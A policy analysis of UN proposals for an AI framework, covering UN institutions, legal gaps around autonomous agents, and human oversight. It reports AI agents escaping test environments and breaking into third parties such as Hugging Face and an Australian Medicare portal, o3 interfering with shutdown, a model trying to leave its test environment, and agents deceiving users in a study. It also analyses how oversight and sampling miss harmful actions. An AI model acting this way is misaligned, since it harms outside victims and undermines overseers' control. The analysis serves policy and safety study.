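# Proposals for a United Nations Framework for Advanced AI: Human Oversight, Concentrated Compute and Data, and the Information Environment

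## What has been proposed at the United Nations, and what the UN can do

On 23 November 2026, United Nations (UN) Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a common way of managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, hosted by the UN and the Barbadian government, he called for a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight (Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). "Multilateral" here means open to all 193 UN member states, not only the few with large AI industries.

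Governments have not yet written the framework. Guterres has listed what it should contain, and two new UN bodies could do some of the preparatory work. Neither Guterres nor these bodies can require governments or companies to do anything.

### The Bridgetown proposal

Guterres read out the list's six elements at the end of the summit, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) gives them in full. Countries would share safety measures and test AI systems in similar ways. They would agree on standards, safeguards and a minimum level of transparency. Independent evaluators would examine and oversee the most advanced models. Countries that could not manage any of this alone would get help.

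These are headings more than rules, though Guterres gave details on a few of them. On testing, he wanted comparable evaluations and a common vocabulary so that countries could interpret each other's results, according to the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. On transparency, he wanted countries to hear about each other's serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). On support, he pointed to a brief that the UN's scientific panel on AI had published the day before. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a safety test in English may be of little use to a health ministry in Bridgetown.

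"Independent oversight" is the least settled part. It could mean a UN inspectorate, a network of national institutes that check each other's work, or private auditors paid by the AI companies. These options would differ greatly in cost and enforcement power.

The timetable is also loose. Guterres asked states to develop the framework within a year, but on the same day he also asked them to "begin discussions" on one, which a government could do by attending a meeting. Three days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He said countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions. The summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. Guterres repeated his call for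 a ban on autonomous weapons while he was in Bridgetown, but that is a separate campaign.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so almost all of the year he asked for will fall in his successor's term. Member states had not yet chosen that successor when he spoke.

The framework is Guterres's proposal and rests on his authority; no group of governments negotiated it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and his co-host at the summit, passed on participants' requests for an international effort to keep the most capable models under human control, stronger institutions in poorer countries, and shared regional pools of computing power. She added her own demand that a government buying an AI service be able to cut it off in an emergency. The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is separate from Guterres's proposal, although he described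 his proposal as "a call from Bridgetown". In both of Xinhua's accounts, the document calls on governments, businesses, lenders and foundations to spend more on AI capacity in the Global South.

He has some political support. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017. By the time of the summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Finland and Norway for the control of frontier AI models. By President Emmanuel Macron's count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders backed a French-led statement on AI security. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part in Bridgetown, though not all drew the same message from it. For the Finnish transport ministry, as reported in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit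 on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, the main point was that people should develop AI in a well-governed way and share its benefits more evenly.

### Frontier AI, agents, compute and open weights

The debate leans on four technical terms.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, translate a contract and answer a medical question. A model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next, so a rule on frontier AI needs a definition that somebody keeps up to date.

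An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account, often without a person approving each step. While a chatbot drafts an email and leaves the user to send it, an agent may find the address, send the message, read the reply and carry on from there. At the summit, Mottley was asked whether a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and she thought it should.

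*Compute* means the chips and processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. During training, a computer processes large amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Governments are interested in compute because advanced chips are expensive physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped and installed, which makes them much easier to track than software.

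An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Users can run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and can monitor how customers use the model or cut off their access.

### What the UN's organs can and cannot do

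The UN Charter of 1945 divides authority among several organs, and their powers differ a great deal.

The General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, can make recommendations to its members but cannot legislate for them. It can make binding decisions on the UN's internal affairs, such as the budget, and create new bodies. In March 2024 it adopted, without a vote, a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which did not require any country to change its laws. The Assembly can also use resolutions to commission studies, set expectations that governments later cite against one another, and open negotiations on a treaty.

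The Security Council can bind every member state, including those that voted against a decision or had no vote. It normally uses this power in particular crises, but it has occasionally made rules close to general law. In 2004, resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. In principle, the Council could do the same for some dangerous use of AI. This would need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and either country could veto a rule it opposed.

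A treaty binds only the states that join it. It reaches companies through the laws those states pass to carry it out, so a treaty on frontier AI would not reach the companies it is mainly meant to govern if their home countries stayed out. Membership does not guarantee action either. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, collapsed because countries that had long since joined the climate treaty could not agree on whether to mention fossil fuels. Guterres blamed pressure from the fossil fuel industry, an explanation that Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026) rated plausible.

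The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff. He can convene meetings, appoint advisers, publish proposals and bring threats to peace to the Security Council's attention, but he cannot commit governments to anything. In Bridgetown, Guterres told reporters that the General Assembly had proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building, with a target of $3 billion, but Verum Signal found that he had proposed it to the Assembly himself. Governments would have to pay into the fund before it had any money, and his framework will have no standing until they adopt it.

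The UN can offer broad membership. Guterres argued in Bridgetown that it has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. The United States government opposes such a role for the UN. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva in July, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. But he also conceded that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to companies. Both points seem right. Every country has an equal vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

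### From an advisory body to a Global Dialogue, 2023–2026

The proposal follows three years of institution-building. In October 2023 Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, made up of 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The experts published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. They examined seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Their recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. They did not recommend an international agency with enforcement powers, though they thought governments might have to consider one if the risks became more serious.

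Later that month the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which they committed to creating the panel and the dialogue. Working out the details took almost another year, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly established both in resolution 79/325. Gill described them to UN News (2025) as "building blocks of a new architecture".

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) took up their posts in early 2026. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, joined Guterres in New York on 1 July to launch a preliminary report (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The following week the Panel presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on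 AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). IISD reported that Guterres named four priorities there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that an international agreement would forbid outright. His Bridgetown list four months later included the other three priorities but not red lines. The omission may reflect a judgement about what governments would accept within a year, or just a choice to begin with the less contentious parts.

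### The mandates of the Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. They gather existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, judge its quality, and write an annual report for the Global Dialogue. They can also publish shorter briefs, such as the one on testing in local languages. The nearest model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which likewise assesses research and leaves policy to governments.

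The resolution confines the Panel to non-military AI and requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The experts may report that a testing method is unreliable, for example, but may not tell governments to ban the models that rely on it. The mandate also gives them no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results. They depend on what researchers and companies choose to publish, which is a handicap because AI companies keep so much private.

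The Global Dialogue is a meeting, not a standing authority. Its mandate, as summarised in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, is to bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society groups to compare experience and discuss how countries might cooperate. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the Geneva session. Gill's office shares the secretariat work with two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and the education, science and culture agency UNESCO.

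Participants in the Global Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, and GDN Online reported at the time of the Geneva session that its purpose was not to forge a treaty. The second session will take place in New York in 2027, alongside a fuller report from the Panel. This falls within Guterres's year, so the session is an obvious place to discuss a draft framework. To negotiate an agreed text, member states would have to give the Global Dialogue a new mandate or set up a separate process, and either would probably require going back to the General Assembly.

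### Three concerns behind the framework

Guterres's case for a framework draws on three worries that recur in his speeches of 2026.

One concern is that people will lose control over what AI systems do. In February he insisted that human control must be "a technical reality - not a slogan", as allAfrica's *Science-Led Governance of AI Can Help Power Sustainable Development* reported, and he asked for meaningful human oversight of every high-stakes decision in fields such as justice, healthcare and credit. In Bridgetown he added that some systems were already behaving in ways their developers had not always foreseen. The Bridgetown list mostly addresses this concern, since testing, standards, transparency and independent evaluation are all ways of finding out what a model will do before people rely on it.

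Another is the concentration of compute, data and the power they bring in a few companies and countries. Ajker Patrika reported his warning in July that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures". The gap extends to basic defences. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, put the number of incident response teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Only the last item on the list, support for countries that need it, deals with this directly. That support would do more to help poorer countries cope with models developed by others than to change who owns the chips.

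The remaining worry is that AI will degrade the information people depend on. In his opening remarks to the Global Dialogue (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), Guterres listed the power to sway elections among the reasons for urgency. Annalena Baerbock, then the president of the General Assembly, spoke at the same meeting about deepfakes (fabricated images and recordings of real people), most of which are sexual and target women and girls. The UN calls what they want to protect *information integrity*, meaning an information environment in which people can find accurate, reliable information and speak freely. None of the six Bridgetown elements mentions it. Negotiators could perhaps include it under transparency, for instance by requiring labels on AI-generated content.

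## The argument that institutions are unprepared for AI that acts on its own

The worry about losing control of AI rests on an argument about law. Most existing rules are designed for a *commanded machine*, one that acts only as a person has instructed or set it to act. If a crane drops its load, a court can ask whether the person responsible for operating or maintaining it took enough care. These rules fit less well when an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal.

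The argument is scattered across several speeches and documents, but its parts fit together like this:

1. Existing rules place duties on a person who directs a machine.
2. An AI agent makes it harder to foresee what the machine will do, to identify who made a decision, and to step in before harm occurs.
3. The harm can cross borders.
4. National rules written for commanded machines therefore leave gaps, and countries need an international agreement to fill them.

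### Who makes the argument

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) argues that institutions built to oversee static models and software with a person in the loop "do not fit agentic AI systems that act in the real world". It says rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should take account of who actually controls an agent. It does not call for a treaty, though, and says elsewhere that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them.

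Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, went further when he addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. In a speech quoted in Dakota Free Press' *Computer Scientists to Security Council* (2026), he said that AI agents from leading companies "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He called for collective action by governments, including licences for frontier AI. In July, he had told reporters that misuses of AI such as cyberattacks "are not limited by borders", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

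When Guterres said that the post-war institutions are "not adequately equipped", he was talking, as allAfrica reported it, about power moving from governments to a few companies and individuals. The remark gives this argument less support than it seems to, because an institution could be too weak to restrain a large company and still have good rules about machines.

The claim about existing rules is broadly true, and two treaties made at the UN illustrate it. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it. The UN cybercrime convention, adopted by the General Assembly in December 2024, requires states that join it to outlaw unauthorised access to computers "when committed intentionally", which presupposes a person with an intention. The road treaty also shows that such a rule can be changed without creating a new institution. An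 amendment in force since July 2022 added one article, under which a vehicle can meet the requirement for a driver by using an automated driving system that complies with national rules.

### How far agents act on their own

The best-known measure of agents' independence comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on software and research tasks, then estimates the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds about half the time. According to the United Nations report, this length has doubled every 6.6 months over the long run and every 4.6 months since October 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by about three and a half, and the faster rate by about six.

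Task length matters to the argument because someone who gives an agent a two-day job and checks only the result has left every decision in between to the agent. The agent may also finish in far less than two days, which leaves even less time to step in. But METR measures agents' competence rather than their obedience, and an agent could work alone for a week and do exactly what its user wanted.

The laboratory evidence on disobedience is thinner. The Panel reported that AI systems in experiments had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In one such experiment, in 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a shutdown might interrupt the work. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow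 it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the interference stopped once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task.

So the result may reflect conflicting instructions more than anything like a wish to survive. This is only partly reassuring, because users often give unclear instructions, and an agent that keeps working after being told to stop is a problem for the user whatever the cause. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes any laboratory result harder to interpret.

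### The incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

The most serious known case involved OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) reported that it had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had reduced the models' usual refusals and placed them in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its live systems to get them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. A week later OpenAI reported that the models had also got into accounts on four other services.

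OpenAI first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed it to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning strategies at odds with what the developer intended.

OpenAI's review uncovered an earlier incident. On 19 June, an internal agent without the safeguards of public models broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after being asked to research medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company has since notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies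 Dozens* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and a Meta model hacked one after a contractor's mistake left it with internet access, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Google confirmed its case only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Cross's *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (2026).

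The full number of episodes is much larger. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands in September, according to the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Most were much less alarming and had no known real-world effect, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment whose tasks could not be solved within that environment. OpenAI nevertheless took the problem seriously enough to pause training of its most capable models.

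These incidents don't support the claim about foresight very well, at least for hacking in general. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Alexander Barry, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, writes that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already led the group to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI knew that it was testing hacking ability with safeguards reduced, but it seems not to have foreseen that the models would leave the test and pick a real target. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, described disconnecting the computer from the internet as an obvious precaution.

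The Australian economist John Quiggin (2026), in *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’*, objected to how people talk about the Medicare case. He pointed out that when failures at the telecoms companies Telstra and Optus left Australians unable to reach the emergency number, everyone blamed the companies rather than their computers. He is right that a company chose to run the agent and can answer for it, even if no human made the decision at each step.

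The claim about time is better supported. The Medicare break-in happened between about four and five in the morning, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team did not document it until almost two months later. No one could have intervened, because no one in a position to do so knew about it.

### What existing law can do

Courts and regulators have plenty of experience with actors that nobody fully controls. An employer must normally pay for harm that its staff cause in the course of their work, even when they disobey orders. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable for damage that one of its drivers caused by blocking a rival's bus, although the company had expressly forbidden its drivers to do this. By analogy, an AI company should not escape liability by showing that its agent ignored instructions.

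The analogy is imperfect because an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits, and software cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. A court can avoid this problem by treating the agent's act as the company's own. A tribunal in British Columbia took roughly this approach in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

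Criminal law is harder to adapt. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit" for offences such as unauthorised access to data. An agent cannot have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it did. That is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did. The headline claim of The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* is that the law "has no idea who to blame". This is a fair description of criminal law but too pessimistic about claims for compensation.

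Under strict liability, anyone who carries on an especially dangerous activity must pay for the damage it causes, however careful they were. English judges made a rule of this kind in the 1860s after water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and American courts apply one to blasting. Strict liability suits AI agents well because the victim does not have to prove carelessness. But these rules mainly cover injury and physical damage, whereas an agent that gets into a company's computers will mostly cause financial loss. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, extends strict liability to software. But only individuals can claim under it, so a bank could not, and it covers only products that someone has put on the market, which excludes an unreleased research model.

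Financial regulators have had to deal with fast automated trading. On 6 May 2010 it helped push the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points, most of which the index regained within the hour. American exchanges now automatically pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast, and brokers must run automatic checks on orders before they reach the market. In August 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The regulator fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls, and did not need to find that anyone had intended the loss.

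This is probably the closest thing to a working rule for AI agents. The firm must have controls that work at machine speed, and it pays a penalty if it does not. But the system depends on investors' orders reaching the market through brokers, who must register with the regulator. An agent on the open internet does not go through a comparable intermediary.

Finally, international law has rules about harm that crosses a border. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states. The word "knowingly" makes this rule hard to apply to AI agents, because a government can hardly stop an agent when the company running it has not noticed what the agent is doing. Governments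 also disagree about how far this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN expert group listed it only as a voluntary norm there.

### An agent hacks a bank in Barbados

Mia Mottley said in Bridgetown that a frontier company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and her example is a good test case. Suppose an agent in an American company's research environment gets into a Barbadian bank's computers, copies customer records and moves some money. The bank has never bought anything from the company.

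Mottley's emergency cut-off would not help here. According to allAfrica, she wanted it to be "a condition of the sale", but there has been no sale. The bank could disconnect its own systems, but it would have no contractual right to make the company stop the agent.

The bank's best claim would be against the company, for negligence. It would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, was careless, and should have foreseen that kind of loss. A year ago, the company might have argued plausibly that it could not have foreseen the loss. That argument is weaker now, because each break-in that a developer discloses makes the next one easier to foresee. The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle, since common-law courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial harm to a stranger. If the agent had been working for one of the company's customers, the court would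 also have to divide responsibility between the company and the customer. If someone had built the agent on an open-weight model, the model's developer might know nothing about it.

The bank could sue in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, or ask a court in Barbados to hear the case because the damage happened there. In Barbados, it would normally need the court's permission to serve the claim abroad, and the company could argue that an American court was more suitable. If the bank won there, it would probably have to collect from assets in the United States. No treaty obliges American courts to help, but California enforces most foreign money judgments under its own statute. The statute excludes fines and other penalties, so Barbados's bank regulator might have more trouble collecting a fine than the bank would have collecting damages.

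Most of the evidence would be in the company's logs. A US federal court can order a company to hand over documents for use in a foreign lawsuit, but the bank has to know which company to ask, and the logs have to exist.

In the Australian case, the agency responsible, Services Australia, learned of the Medicare break-in because OpenAI told it. OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the event. According to Information Age, the email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff found it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email arrived. Australia is a rich country with a large cybersecurity agency, and its prime minister could discuss the matter by phone with OpenAI's chief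 executive, Sam Altman. An institution without those advantages, such as a bank in Bridgetown, might wait longer to find out.

So notification is the step that fails, because no international rule requires a company to tell a foreign victim that its agent broke in, to do so within a fixed time, or to keep the logs that would prove it. The other steps would be slow, expensive and uncertain, but a determined bank could attempt them under existing law.

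National laws could fill much of this gap. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so those two governments could cover most cases by requiring their companies to notify victims anywhere in the world. Australia expects to introduce national standards in 2027, which may oblige AI companies to report accidental hacks. Barbados could pass a similar law, but a company with few customers there would have little to lose by ignoring it. Without an international rule on notification, small countries would rely on the goodwill of the American and Chinese governments. That seems a fairly good reason to have such a rule, but it is not a reason for international rules on everything else an agent might do.

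### Resilience instead of new rules for models

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give grounds for a different approach in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutions to reform, and they consider societal resilience, roughly a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

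Because this position does not defend existing institutions, it differs from that of Guterres mostly on what to do first. For the bank in Barbados, a policy of resilience would mean better security, working backups and somebody to check the inbox at weekends. The incidents give this approach some support. Hugging Face had good defences and stopped the intrusion itself, and the weakness in the Medicare portal needed fixing regardless of who found it. A bank that can keep out an AI agent will also be better at keeping out criminals, which a treaty on frontier models would not achieve.

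But the pace at which organisations adopt AI had little to do with these incidents. OpenAI has attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an internal research model that it never meant to release, and Services Australia had not chosen to use the agent that got into its portal. An organisation that is slow to adopt AI can still be attacked by someone else's. AI also does well at tasks whose results can be checked, and hacking is one of them, since a break-in either works or does not. Resilience also costs money that many countries do not have.

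A duty to notify victims would help with resilience, because victims cannot repair the damage from a break-in they do not know about. Supporters of the Bridgetown proposal and believers in resilience could probably agree on this point.

### New gaps and old ones

Many of the problems cited as new in this argument are old. Victims of hacking have always struggled to identify the hacker, reach a defendant abroad and collect any money. Well before 2010, trading firms had programs too fast for humans to supervise. Prosecutors have long found it hard to convict a company when no individual in it had the necessary intent. Agents make these problems worse mainly through their numbers. A legal system that can handle a few contested break-ins a year may not cope if even a small share of the episodes Mills described lead to claims.

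Two gaps do look new. One is that an AI agent can break into a computer without anyone having intended it, whereas someone is guilty of an ordinary hack even if the police never find them. An offence that requires intent, like the one in the UN cybercrime convention, may then apply to nobody. Governments could add to the convention to cover such cases, much as they added to an existing treaty to cover driverless cars.

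The other new gap is that the company responsible may not know what its agent has done. If companies had been required to report incidents on discovery, Australia would have learned of the June break-in in August instead of September. For Australia to learn of it any sooner, a rule would have had to make companies monitor their agents while the agents are running.

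## Human oversight as a rule: what it would require and where it fails

Almost no government objects to human control of AI in principle. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons, told a meeting in Geneva in September 2026 that human control helps keep the use of these weapons lawful. But it wanted states to choose the "forms and methods" of control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. No state could break a rule that let it choose its own form of control, so a UN framework would have to specify who must be able to do what.

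*Human oversight* means that a human reviewer has the authority, information and time to understand, stop or reverse what an AI system does. An inspector can check all three, for example by looking at what the reviewer's screen shows, how long the reviewer spends on each case, and whether the stop button works.

### Approval, supervision and limits

A health ministry that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers could oversee the agent in several ways. A clerk could approve every payment before it goes out. The agent could pay on its own while an official watches and can interrupt. Or officials could decide in advance whom the agent may pay, how much and when, and review the results afterwards. Engineers often call the clerk a "human in the loop" and the watching official a "human on the loop".

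| Level of oversight | Information the person needs | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The invoice, the matching order and the agent's reason for paying | Enough to check each payment before it goes out | To refuse a payment |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | A live view of payments, with alerts for unusual ones | Enough to react between the first sign of trouble and the harm | To halt the agent without asking a superior |
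| Control over goals and limits | What the agent can do, and how it behaved in tests | Weeks before launch, and regular reviews afterwards | To set limits that the agent cannot change, and to withdraw it |

Each level could have its own check. For approval, a regulator could require the ministry to record how long the clerk had each invoice open and how many invoices the clerk refused. For supervision, the regulator could hold unannounced drills and time how long the official takes to stop the agent. For limits, a tester could try to make the agent pay somebody who is not on the list.

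Supervision is the hardest of these to do well, because it depends on a person reacting in time. In the weapons talks, Singapore said that air defence can leave too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully, because a missile may arrive within seconds of detection (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Software agents can act just as fast, and they also work at night, when the official may be asleep.

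A ministry can combine the levels. It might let the agent pay known suppliers small sums within fixed limits, but require a clerk's approval for a new supplier or a changed bank account.

### What the European Union requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is probably the most developed oversight rule for civilian AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess loan applications. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The overseer must also have a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state. The safe state matters for an agent because stopping it halfway through a batch of payments could leave some suppliers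 paid twice and others not at all.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act explicitly covers information and authority, but it sets no minimum review time or maximum number of cases per reviewer. A company could meet much of Article 14 on paper with one well-trained reviewer who has far too much to check.

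The Act requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, but generally doesn't specify whether it should take the form of approval, supervision or limits. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

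These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. UN negotiators therefore have no record of enforcement to learn from. The Act's list of high-risk uses would also leave out many agents. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending, which is not on the list.

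### Do human supervisors catch errors?

Article 14 requires that overseers be made aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. Experiments suggest that awareness is not enough to prevent it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

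A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, but for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, a gap of about 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This shows that trained doctors still followed bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure whether the training helped.

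These people were checking a recommendation, whereas someone who oversees an agent has to follow a series of actions. Fewer studies have looked at this, and the results are not encouraging. In 2026 researchers built a simulation platform called HAT-Lab and had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had turned against them, in nine scenarios from healthcare to software development. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. These agents were misleading their users on purpose, and ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues had 248 people use agents for tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Users tended to trust plans that looked plausible, whether or not the plans were good.

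Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People who know an agent well seem to stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. A rule that required approval of every step would push them back to a method they had abandoned.

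The design of the review also matters, because people agree more often when refusing takes more work than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The ministry's clerk should therefore be able to refuse a payment with one click and explain later.

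### Reviewing 50,000 actions a day

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes can check only a limited number of actions a day. Suppose an organisation's agents take 50,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check. A reviewer could check 240 in eight hours, so the organisation would need 209 reviewers. Few organisations would hire that many, because they bought the agents to save labour.

They could check a random sample instead. A 1% sample would be 500 actions, slightly more than two reviewers can handle. Suppose that ten of the 50,000 actions each day are harmful. Each has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. It would take about a week to reach an even chance of finding one, and by then the agents would have taken about 70 harmful actions. Random sampling is useful for estimating how often agents misbehave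 over several months, but it does little to stop them.

The 10% also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful action they see. In a visual search experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Harmful actions in our example are rarer still, at one in 5,000. If the reviewer missed 30% of them, the chance of catching at least one in a day would fall from 10% to about 7%.

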